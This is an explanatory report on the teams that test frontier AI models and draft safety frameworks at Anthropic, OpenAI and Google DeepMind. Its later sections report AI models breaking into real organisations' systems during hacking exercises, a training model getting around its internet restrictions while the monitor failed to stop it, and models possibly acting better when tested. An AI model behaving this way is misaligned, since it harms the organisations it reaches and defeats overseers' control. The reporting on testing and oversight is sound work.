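In February 2025, five members of the team were at a conference in Santa Clara when they learned from a controlled trial that the next Claude model might help terrorists make biological weapons. They rushed back to a hotel room and spent hours analyzing the data, but still did not know whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed the release of the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by 10 days. Graham recalled the episode in a TIME investigation, which the news site Hvylya relayed.

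A month later Anthropic published results from small trials of this kind. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some using Claude and some using only the internet. The groups with Claude seemed to do better, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Biodefence experts who probed the model had mixed opinions. Government institutes in the United States and Britain had also tested it before release, and Anthropic used their analysis when deciding which safeguards to apply. It concluded that its models were still below the level that called for stricter safeguards, but were getting closer to it.

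The next major model, Claude Opus 4, followed in May. Goldman credits the red team's assessments with leading Anthropic to release it under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter tier of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy that it had not used before. Engineers had to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and add filters against questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional", so it did not require conclusive evidence from the team.

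A worrying test result delayed one launch, though only by ten days, and the public learned of the delay from the company's own staff. A few months later, results from the same team changed the terms of another launch. In both cases, housing the testers in the policy department seems to have given them more influence.

### Mythos Preview and the hacking tests

The hacking tests had a larger effect in April 2026. After finding a flaw in software, an attacker still needs a working method of using it to do harm, called an exploit. Earlier in the year the red team had used Claude to search the Firefox browser's code for flaws, and then tested whether Claude could build exploits for them unaided, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026).

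Claude Mythos Preview was much better at this than its predecessors. Anthropic's system card for the model reported a "striking leap" in scores on many tests over Claude Opus 4.6. The testers were most concerned that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the components of an attack and then join those components into a complete one. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post on the red team's blog, gave this ability as one of the main reasons for not releasing the model generally. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and offered it through Project Glasswing, a programme for selected organisations that would use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software.

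When Anthropic made that decision, its evidence on exploits was largely qualitative. The testers had asked the model to find and attack previously unknown flaws in real software, then judged the results. They could not measure the model's ability well because no public benchmark (a standard set of test problems) was hard enough.

Two suitable benchmarks appeared over the following month. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. A program scores each attempt, rather than a human or AI judge, and the top score means that the model can run arbitrary code inside the engine. Mythos Preview reached the top score on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it under the same conditions, though one did on two flaws with the help of specialised software. ExploitGym,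 which four universities and research institutes developed with help from security researchers at AI companies, has 898 tasks. Mythos Preview completed 157 of them as intended within two hours each, and Opus 4.6 completed 15.

Anthropic ran the Claude models in both tests itself, and the ExploitBench team checked the results and transcripts afterwards. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also ran its own tests. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it called the model a step up over earlier frontier models, with significant improvement on multi-stage simulated attacks.

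Cheng and colleagues describe "our" motivations for the restricted launch but do not say who made the decision. Outsiders therefore know that the tests strongly influenced the decision, but not whether Graham's team recommended the restriction or could have insisted on it.

At a summit in Washington that month, Clark confirmed that the company had briefed the Trump administration on the model, according to *Anthropic co-founder confirms the company briefed the Trump administration on Mythos*. Anthropic was suing the Department of Defense at the time for labelling the company a supply-chain risk. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, urged quick government action in response to the test results.

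### Evidence and advertisement

Housing testers in a policy department makes it easier for government officials to reach them. An official who wants to know whether a model could help with a nuclear weapon needs to talk to somebody who understands the test, and at Anthropic that person already worked for the executive who dealt with governments.

Staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, tested Claude in a classified environment because the relevant knowledge is too sensitive to share with a company. Anthropic shared methods it had developed for chemical and biological risks, and the agency adapted them. The two then built a tool that flags dangerous conversations about nuclear subjects. Clark told Goldman that the red team's tests were the direct basis for the company's forecast to the White House that really powerful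 systems would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027.

Another advantage is distance from the people who build and sell the product, since Clark's department had no model to ship. A tester whose manager has a launch date to meet may find it awkward to ask for two more weeks of testing.

Although the team was housed in the policy department, it sat partly inside research, and its tests were part of the process leading to each release. Anthropic presented the testing as a commercial advantage. In its March 2025 report, it wrote that the work "helps us move faster, not slower", because a company that has agreed on its tests and thresholds in advance can proceed with more confidence.

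The argument against housing the team in the policy department is that the department can use alarming results for its own purposes. Jen Weedon, who teaches at Columbia University and studies red teaming, told Goldman that the team's position probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington and showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy". Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department staffer, described the same effect with approval. In her experience, companies that make safety central to their strategy help shape the rules, and the trust they earn determines who gets the most valuable government work.

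Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, makes a much harsher version of this criticism, accusing Amodei of regulatory capture by frightening lawmakers into passing rules that would help Anthropic and hurt its rivals. Amodei called this "an outrageous lie". Clark responds to the milder version by saying that the team exists primarily to produce insights about safety rather than about products, but he doesn't deny the commercial benefit. He told Goldman he expected the work to lead eventually to a far larger market for AI, and he later told Field, in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*, that Anthropic had always regarded its safety spending as "not a cost center but a profit center".

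The mixed motive isn't really in dispute, but it is harder to tell whether it distorts what officials hear. The team seems unlikely to have invented its results, at least for Mythos Preview, because a government laboratory with no stake in Anthropic's sales also found a large improvement. Selective reporting is much harder to rule out, since a team can report each result accurately and still give a lopsided impression by running and publicising the most dramatic tests. In July 2026, Anthropic's job advert *Lead, Frontier Red Team* asked applicants for a strategy to share research "for maximum impact" and for a willingness to shut down research and communication that would have little impact. Any research manager might want that, but public-relations staff also judge their work this way.

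The team's record up to 2025 is some evidence against the charge, because it disclosed failures by Claude that a lobbyist trying to frighten a senator would probably have left out. Its March report included the failed weapon plans and the hacking tasks that Claude couldn't do. That August, Keane Lucas of the red team told an audience at DEF CON, a large hacker convention, that Claude had won contests against people but had also made up flags and drifted into musings on the philosophy of security.

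Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Wall Street Journal that he didn't think anyone had a method of testing advanced AI systems safely and effectively. If he is right, a direct line from testers to officials also gets mistaken findings to Washington faster.

Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, said in 2025 that nobody could know whether Anthropic would put its business second when its policy team raised a legitimate national security concern, which he considered the real test. The restricted launch of Mythos Preview is evidence that it sometimes will, since the company temporarily gave up general sales of its most capable model. Shelving the model would have been stronger evidence, but Anthropic gave major technology companies access through Glasswing and later extended access to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

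### The split of March 2026

On 11 March 2026, four weeks before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic moved the red team into the new Anthropic Institute, alongside Economic Research and Societal Impacts (which studies how people use AI). Clark continued to oversee the team as Head of Public Benefit, while Sarah Heck took over Public Policy, including its lobbyists.

Clark told Field that he had been thinking about such a role since November and that AI was progressing quickly. He also felt that in 2025 he had spent more time on policy matters such as SB 53, California's AI safety law, than on AI research and other subjects he wanted to follow. These reasons had little to do with conflicts of interest. The announcement came days after Anthropic sued the government over the supply-chain label, and Clark said the dispute had not directly changed the Institute's research plans.

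The two departments now had different jobs. Public Policy would work where Anthropic "has defined priorities and perspectives", including export controls, energy prices and the transparency of models. The Institute, which had promised candour, would draw on information that only the builders of frontier models have. This is a modest but real improvement on the old arrangement, because an economist there whose finding undercuts one of Anthropic's proposals to Congress no longer reports to the executive promoting that proposal.

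The separation was untidy in practice. Well after March, some Anthropic job advertisements, including *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, still placed the team in the Policy organisation, possibly because nobody had updated the text. In June the company filed a post on attackers' techniques under both "Policy" and "Frontier Red Team". By July, the advertisement for a team lead listed Policy among the "other" teams the lead would work with, but the job still included demonstrations for policymakers and travel to Washington.

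The same people also kept speaking about policy. In June Clark gave the interview published as Reason's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026). Graham called for industry-wide safety standards in July, as Revell reported in *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (2026). In September Clark discussed what companies should do about AI's dangers with Inskeep and Al-Waheidi in *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026). An official listening to Clark or Graham still gets research findings and company recommendations from the same person, though it would be strange to forbid testers from saying what should follow from their tests.

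Field asked Clark what would happen if the Institute found something that made Anthropic look bad. Clark answered that the co-founders had similar values about disclosure, and that he and Amodei had agreed the week before that transparency was important even when it caused public-relations problems. He mentioned no rule that would let the Institute publish over an objection. The Institute also has no fixed share of the computing power its experiments need. Anthropic sets aside resources for training new frontier models and divides the rest week by week according to "what seems most important". Clark expected no conflicts over this allocation. Lin had wondered whether the same leaders would still be in charge when a difficult decision came, and that concern applies about equally to the Institute, whose freedom depends on those leaders.

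### What the Institute has published

A week after the launch, the Societal Impacts team published interviews with nearly 81,000 Claude users about their hopes and fears about AI (listed in Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*). Most of the work must have predated the Institute. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, later drew on the interviews in the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), quoting a worker in Colombia who had found time to cook with their mother. That passage does not mention the users' fears.

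*Scenarios for our Economic Future*, by Anthropic's economists, models the American economy in 2030 under different assumptions about AI. In the milder scenarios, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages are flat or rising. In the fastest-growing ones, society becomes far richer, but the wages and job prospects of knowledge workers suffer. This result is uncomfortable for Anthropic because it suggests that the company's product may harm its customers' employees. However, Anthropic's lobbyists already want Congress to prepare for such losses, and the result supports the framework on Anthropic's *Policy* page for responding to disruption in the labour market.

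Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by the Institute, proposes three measures: how much AI research AI itself carries out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. It includes Anthropic's own figures for each, which rivals and critics could use. It also supports Dario Amodei's public call to slow the pace of frontier development. Anthropic said it planned to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its internal risk teams' so that they could verify such figures. If it does, readers will depend less on the Institute to report them honestly.

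The red team's recent output is mostly about cyber defence. By November 2026 Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page featured a free-to-join service that scans open-source software for flaws, and a project that used Claude to prove security properties in more than 100 software libraries. The team's 2025 blog covered cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems, but the current page lists national security instead of biosecurity. National security may just be a broader label that includes biology, or another team may have taken over the biology tests.

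On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published under the red team's name, that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. One of the models was Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. The break-ins happened during capture-the-flag hacking exercises with Irregular, an outside testing firm. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the test environment connected to the internet.

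Some observers suspected promotion here too. The full title of Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* ends with the question "Real worry or marketing?" The story does advertise the AI's skill at breaking into companies, but it also exposed a failure of supervision in the tests that are supposed to make the models safe, so it would be a damaging way to seek attention. The timing is a better reason for caution about the Institute's candour. Anthropic searched its records of more than 141,000 test runs only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

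The July account was also incomplete. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic's Alignment team published in September, added a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic had missed a set of transcripts in its first search and noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including all of the red team's, and found no other case as serious.

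## Who writes the safety frameworks and launch reports at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

David Robinson wrote up much of what OpenAI published about its test results. He worked on the safety team but came from technology policy rather than machine learning. At Google DeepMind, safety researchers, governance researchers and managers have put their names to the company's safety framework. A late report on one Google DeepMind model led 60 British lawmakers to accuse the company of breaking a promise.

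### A policy specialist on the safety team

Robinson trained as a lawyer and co-founded Upturn, a Washington nonprofit that studies how technology affects civil rights. His 2022 book, *Voices in the Code*, describes how surgeons, patients and officials argued for about a decade over the formula that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Statisticians could predict how many years of life each version would save, but they couldn't say how to weigh those years against fairness to older patients. Safety frameworks also involve value judgments that technical predictions can't settle.

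He resigned in October 2026 after about three and a half years at OpenAI. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he led transparency work on the safety team. A Bloomberg story that Deccan Chronicle published as *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) says he "previously" led that work, so he may have held another post when he resigned.

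The Chinese technology site ifanr reported that Robinson led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) gives the same number of launches. Both accounts probably come from Robinson's own description of his job. OpenAI did not name the framework's authors, so outsiders can't tell which clauses he wrote, edited or received from an executive.

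Robinson's position was new in that it put policy expertise inside the safety team. OpenAI's policy researchers had led the GPT-4 system card from their own team, and the first version of the framework, from December 2023, listed Policy Research among the teams that the Preparedness team would consult. By April 2025 OpenAI had disbanded what was left of that group, and the second version of the framework doesn't mention it.

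### From a test to a published report

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates an unprecedented danger, for example by helping an expert design a new biological weapon.

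The process starts with automated tests, which staff run on every covered model before release. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. Before testing, they set a score for each test that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. The biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release, and include practical problems such as fixing a failed laboratory procedure.

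Staff then compile the scores, and any context needed to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to extract dangerous help. The group isn't bound by the scores and may discount a high one if the test was badly designed.

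For a model at the High threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the harm could happen, match each with a safeguard, give evidence of how well the safeguards work, and estimate the remaining risk. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further, or strengthening them.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. OpenAI wrote into the framework that the group cannot "filibuster". The company's leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, but the safety staff don't control this oversight.

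It is also unclear who belongs to the group. OpenAI describes it in the framework as a cross-functional group of company leaders, but in the announcement of the same version called it a team of internal safety leaders. A lobbyist or a product manager could fit the first description but probably not the second.

As the last step in major launches, OpenAI promises to publicly disclose what it tested, the results in each tracked category, its reasons for releasing the model, and any other decisive context. For a model beyond the High threshold, it also has to describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect intellectual property or safety. OpenAI sets no publication deadline in the framework and doesn't name anyone who must approve the text.

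Robinson worked mostly on this last stage, where the writer has a lot of discretion in deciding which context was "decisive" and how to condense a ten-page argument about a flawed biology test into a paragraph. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the internal reports, but the framework doesn't require it to check the public report against them. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and may report suspected violations. A tester who thought the public report was misleading could compare it with the summary and complain.

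OpenAI also decides which launches need a report. When it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it told TechCrunch that the model wouldn't get a system card because it wasn't a frontier model. Under the framework OpenAI published the next day, the Safety Advisory Group decides such questions when a model's status is ambiguous.

### The clause about a rival's dangerous model

The "Marginal risk" section allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires of itself if it can rigorously confirm that another company has released a model with High or Critical capability and weaker protections than OpenAI has promised. OpenAI must first judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other company's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

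Fortune (2025) treated this clause as a change of policy and noted that OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk. OpenAI listed it as a clarification in the framework's change log. The old limit isn't exactly comparable, because "medium" referred to the risk left after safeguards, and OpenAI dropped that scale in the new version. But readers did learn something new from the clause about when OpenAI might relax its own requirements. Fortune reported that safety and security experts were divided over the update, and that several praised OpenAI for publishing it.

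The case for the clause is practical. Strict filters block some legitimate biologists as well as the rare terrorist. If the terrorist can get the same help from a competitor, the filters protect fewer people but still inconvenience the biologists.

To see how much of the question technical staff could answer, suppose testers posing as attackers get dangerous help from a rival's model in 60 of 100 attempts, and from OpenAI's model in 5. OpenAI considers loosening a filter that has been blocking vaccine researchers, which would raise its own figure to 20. Safety staff with access to the rival's model can measure all three numbers and confirm that 20 is still well below 60.

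Staff would find it much harder to show that the change adds no meaningful risk to the world. That depends on how many attackers would have used the rival's model anyway, and on whether the rival repairs it next month and leaves OpenAI with the weaker product. Staff could estimate these things, but they couldn't find the answer by testing a model. Even with perfect estimates, somebody would have to decide how much extra danger counts as "meaningful" and how much of it the vaccine research justifies. Biologists, engineers and lobbyists have no special authority on those questions.

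OpenAI's rule could also affect other companies. OpenAI wrote that it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid a race to the bottom, which limits how far it can loosen its safeguards in one step. But a third company could then adopt the same rule and compare itself with OpenAI's loosened safeguards, and the least careful company would end up influencing the minimum for all of them. Predicting this requires understanding how companies and governments behave, which policy staff study.

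The Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary launch. OpenAI has not committed to acknowledging this step publicly. The group might therefore accept weaker safeguards because of a competitor without anyone invoking the marginal-risk clause, unless it applies the clause's conditions to its everyday decisions.

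Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Robinson proposed the clause, inherited it or argued against it. Changes to the framework follow the same procedure as launches, in which the Safety Advisory Group recommends and the leadership decides. The Preparedness team, which was responsible for maintaining the first version, had by then lost its second head in less than a year, which can't have made it easier for technical staff to resist a change they disliked.

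### A legal version, and a model beyond the rules

Since May 2026 OpenAI has also had a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, arguing that it didn't fit the definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. The European code requires companies to assess manipulation, so OpenAI had to address it again, though it calls its approach exploratory.

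When it announced the legal document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have Critical hacking capabilities. At that threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

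OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads had stopped, but some training and testing continued under stricter security rules. OpenAI had also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitored.

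OpenAI promised to revise its safety framework after one of its models broke into Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody had been monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*. The company was still linking to the 2025 framework, which ifanr described as the current version in October.

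OpenAI had expected to make the revision before reaching the Critical threshold, but it reached the threshold first. The document, whose drafting Robinson had led, allowed two readings. OpenAI's defenders can argue that the new security rules were the missing standard and that work complying with them could continue. On a stricter reading, OpenAI should have stopped all Astra development until it had finished that standard.

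### Robinson's resignation

In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, Robinson announced that he had quit and argued that OpenAI's "culture is broken". News that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers had come out the day before, but TechCrunch did not connect the dismissals with his resignation.

OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards, a practice it calls iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as models become more capable. Much of his evidence came from that summer, including the Hugging Face break-in. According to ifanr's summary, he also described a later case in which a model in training got around its internet restrictions. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down automatically, although OpenAI had designed it to do so.

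Robinson then cited Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier. Christiano had written that rapid progress created a real risk of catastrophically and irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near future. Robinson argued that if Christiano is right, the company has to stop relying on trial and error and come close to getting things right the first time, because it may not get a second try.

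His model for how to do that was nuclear power stations and busy airports, which use several layers of protection and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. He added that at OpenAI he had "never encountered a colleague who had experience making airplanes fly safely", running nuclear reactors without a meltdown, or helping the financial system grow without a collapse, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relayed from TechCrunch.

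It is telling that the person who oversaw 12 launch reports never met anyone at OpenAI who had worked on aircraft or reactors, since engineers from those industries would have been obvious people to consult. Still, a few of OpenAI's thousands of employees may have that background without ever having met him.

The comparison has a weakness that Robinson partly acknowledged. Aviation engineers know a great deal about how aircraft fail, but AI researchers don't have a complete definition of alignment, and models may recognise a test and behave better during it. Robinson therefore also called for a new science of alignment before anyone builds significantly stronger models. Even without that science, nuclear-style planning would help with ordinary lapses, such as a monitor that doesn't cover every system.

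OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". He said it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, and is strengthening security, monitoring, training and its work with outside evaluators. There was some recent evidence for this. Constantin reported that, in the week of the essay, OpenAI shelved a launch of Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. In November the company began placing assessors from four outside organisations within its offices, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. The published parts of Pusateri's reply did not address the lack of staff from high-hazard industries.

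Many readers attacked Robinson's motives instead. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, commenters complained that people kept leaving AI companies with moral qualms and valuable shares. Some wanted every such essay to disclose the author's stake. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public-relations firm but wrote that he alone had decided to speak. His finances may explain why he could afford to resign in public, but they are irrelevant to whether OpenAI's monitoring failed.

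In the passages that reporters quoted, Robinson complains about the pace of work. He wrote that he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting" between launches that they rarely considered big changes and even more rarely made them. He concluded that much of the pressure for safety would have to come from outside the company. He doesn't accuse anyone in those passages of altering a safety report, and he describes his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. A launch report could go wrong if policy staff displaced safety staff, but an accurate report can also arrive too late in the process to change anything.

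### The names on Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind puts names on its announcements. It introduced its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, a few days before an international AI summit in Seoul. The framework is built on Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a serious danger without added safeguards. Anca Dragan, Helen King and Allan Dafoe signed the announcement. Dragan, a roboticist, led the company's work on AI safety and alignment. King managed its responsibility work. Dafoe, a political scientist who had founded the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, led research on frontier safety and governance.

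Five people signed the update of 4 February 2025. Rohin Shah is an alignment researcher, while Lewis Ho and Joslyn Barnhart, a former professor of political science, work on governance. The other two were Celine Smith and Claudia van der Salm. Dragan and King signed again for the third version in September 2025, joined by Four Flynn, who ran security.

Governance researchers at Google DeepMind had been close to the testing from early on. Toby Shevlane, whose Oxford dissertation is the main outside account of the GPT-2 decision, later joined the company and was first author on a 2023 paper about how to test models for extreme risks. As far as their public roles show, none of the blog post's nine signatories came from Google's lobbying operation, but lawyers and government-affairs staff could have edited every paragraph without signing the post.

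The February 2025 version, published two months before OpenAI's clause about rivals, contains a similar judgement. Google DeepMind wrote that its safeguards would protect society effectively only if other companies adopted similar ones, and that its own adoption of them might depend on whether they did. This is looser than OpenAI's clause, which has conditions attached, including a public acknowledgement. The byline includes an alignment researcher and two governance researchers, which suggests that people who know the subject can accept such a clause, or at least put their names to a document containing one.

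### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental and its most intelligent model yet, but published no model card with it. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that this was because Google considered the release experimental and wanted feedback from a limited launch. She said Google intended to publish the card when the model became generally available, and that the model had already been through safety testing and attempts to make it misbehave.

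Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Outside experts complained that it was thin and that Google hadn't mentioned the Frontier Safety Framework in it. Google published a fuller version, with results under the framework, on 28 April. The model became generally available on 17 June. The fuller report was therefore early by Doshi's standard, which was general availability, but about a month late by the ordinary standard, which is when people can first use the model.

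The delay mattered because the tests had found that the model's hacking skills had passed an early-warning threshold. Google DeepMind sets that threshold below one of its Critical Capability Levels, none of which the model had reached. Members of the public were using the model for weeks before they could learn about the test result.

On 29 August TIME reported that 60 members of the British Parliament, from several parties, had signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, organised the letter. The signatories, including former defence secretary Des Browne and online children's rights campaigner Beeban Kidron, accused the company of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google and 15 other companies had accepted at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The companies had promised to be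 open about how they assess and manage severe risks, and to explain how outsiders such as governments take part.

A Google spokesperson replied that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute rigorously checked its models.

Google can defend itself on the letter of the commitments, which set no deadline in days and allow companies to withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details. But in April Google argued that the launch didn't count yet, not that the missing information was dangerous or secret. Yet anyone with a web browser could soon use the model for free. The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to commit to dates for future reports.

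Google hasn't said who chose the timing. Doshi, who ran the product, gave the explanation. If her account is right, staff had already done safety tests before the launch, so the delay came from a choice about when to publish rather than a lack of results. The choice also depended on the label "experimental", which describes a product's release stage, not how dangerous it is. Product managers therefore probably had a large say. There is no public evidence that policy staff ordered the delay, or that the safety researchers on the framework's bylines agreed to it.

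### An author inside the team or a reviewer outside it

A company that wants policy expertise in its safety documents can hire someone like Robinson onto the safety team or send drafts to a separate policy department for review. The choice affects small disputes about wording. An author on the safety team can ask a tester what an odd biology score means before writing about it. A reviewer in another department sees the sentence when it is nearly finished, usually can't check it against the data, and may report to an executive who is trying to pass or stop a bill.

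The reviewer also has advantages. A lawyer or lobbyist can see that a loosely worded promise will become enforceable under a state law, which a tester could easily miss. Someone in another department is also less likely to share the team's blind spots or exhaustion. Robinson knew the subject and the people, but he was working through the same series of launches as the rest of the team.

OpenAI now seems to use both arrangements, for different documents. It filed the Frontier Governance Framework under "Safety" on its website in May 2026. Six days later it filed *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) under "Global Affairs". The blueprint proposes a national law that builds on state safety laws. Keeping the company's account of its own safeguards separate from its requests to Congress is sensible, but the website labels don't show who edited either text.

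The author inside the team is the better choice for accuracy, because a mistake about a test is easier to prevent than to catch in review. But neither arrangement gives the writer any power over the launch. Robinson's reports were published with models that OpenAI's leadership had decided to release, and at Google the product side explained why a report would come later.

California's law, in force since January 2026, has since changed this a little. A developer must now publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it deploys the model, so a safety team can point to a legal deadline when the report isn't ready. The law exempts access given to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and a company could try to claim this exemption for an "experimental" release.

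## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both left themselves room to relax their safeguards if competitors were less careful. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, however, Anthropic (2023) wrote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one. In February 2026 it adopted a new version, based on what one company can usefully promise when its rivals have promised less.

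### The promise of 2023

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 1 was for models that obviously couldn't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at Level 2 because it could provide some worrying information but was no real help to an attacker. A Level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

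Each level had two sets of safeguards. Anthropic needed the first, mainly security against theft, before training a model at that level, and the second, such as filters and tests in which experts tried to extract dangerous help, before releasing one. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, it would pause training, delay the release, or both.

The testing schedule was meant to let Anthropic catch a model before it became dangerous. Staff would test a model each time its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and would set the tests to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which they expected real danger. A model that narrowly avoided a warning in one round would therefore be at only about two-thirds of the dangerous level by the next. If a test triggered a warning and the security wasn't ready, Anthropic would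 stop training and check whether the test had been too sensitive. If it hadn't, Anthropic would not resume training until the security was in place.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed one exception to the pause, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe, and said it would consult governments before using it. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed the British government's support for responsible scaling policies and described the promise to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the company's own policy.

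Anthropic had begun to soften the promise before 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still required a pause in training if Level 3 security wasn't ready. But in a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it did, it would acknowledge how risky AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to act. Version 2.2 also stopped requiring Level 3 security to protect against theft by employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights. That change took effect in May 2025, the same month Anthropic first applied Level 3 to a model.

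### What the new text changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and separately lists the measures it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
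|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training or delay release whenever the next level's safeguards aren't ready | Pause training of models that need Level 3 security until that security is ready | Delay only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| A careless rival | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its requirements if it admits the overall risk and lobbies for regulation | Anthropic may go ahead, but has to explain the comparison with rivals in a published report |
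| What Anthropic promises alone | Safeguards that match each level of danger | Safeguards that keep risk "below acceptable levels" | Achievable measures, and public goals that it will grade itself on |
| What it publishes | Test results, where possible, after release | Summaries of its capability and safeguards reports at release | A Risk Report every three to six months |

The two lists nearly match for a model that could help someone with a science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic is keeping its Level 3 safeguards and expects to meet the industry standard.

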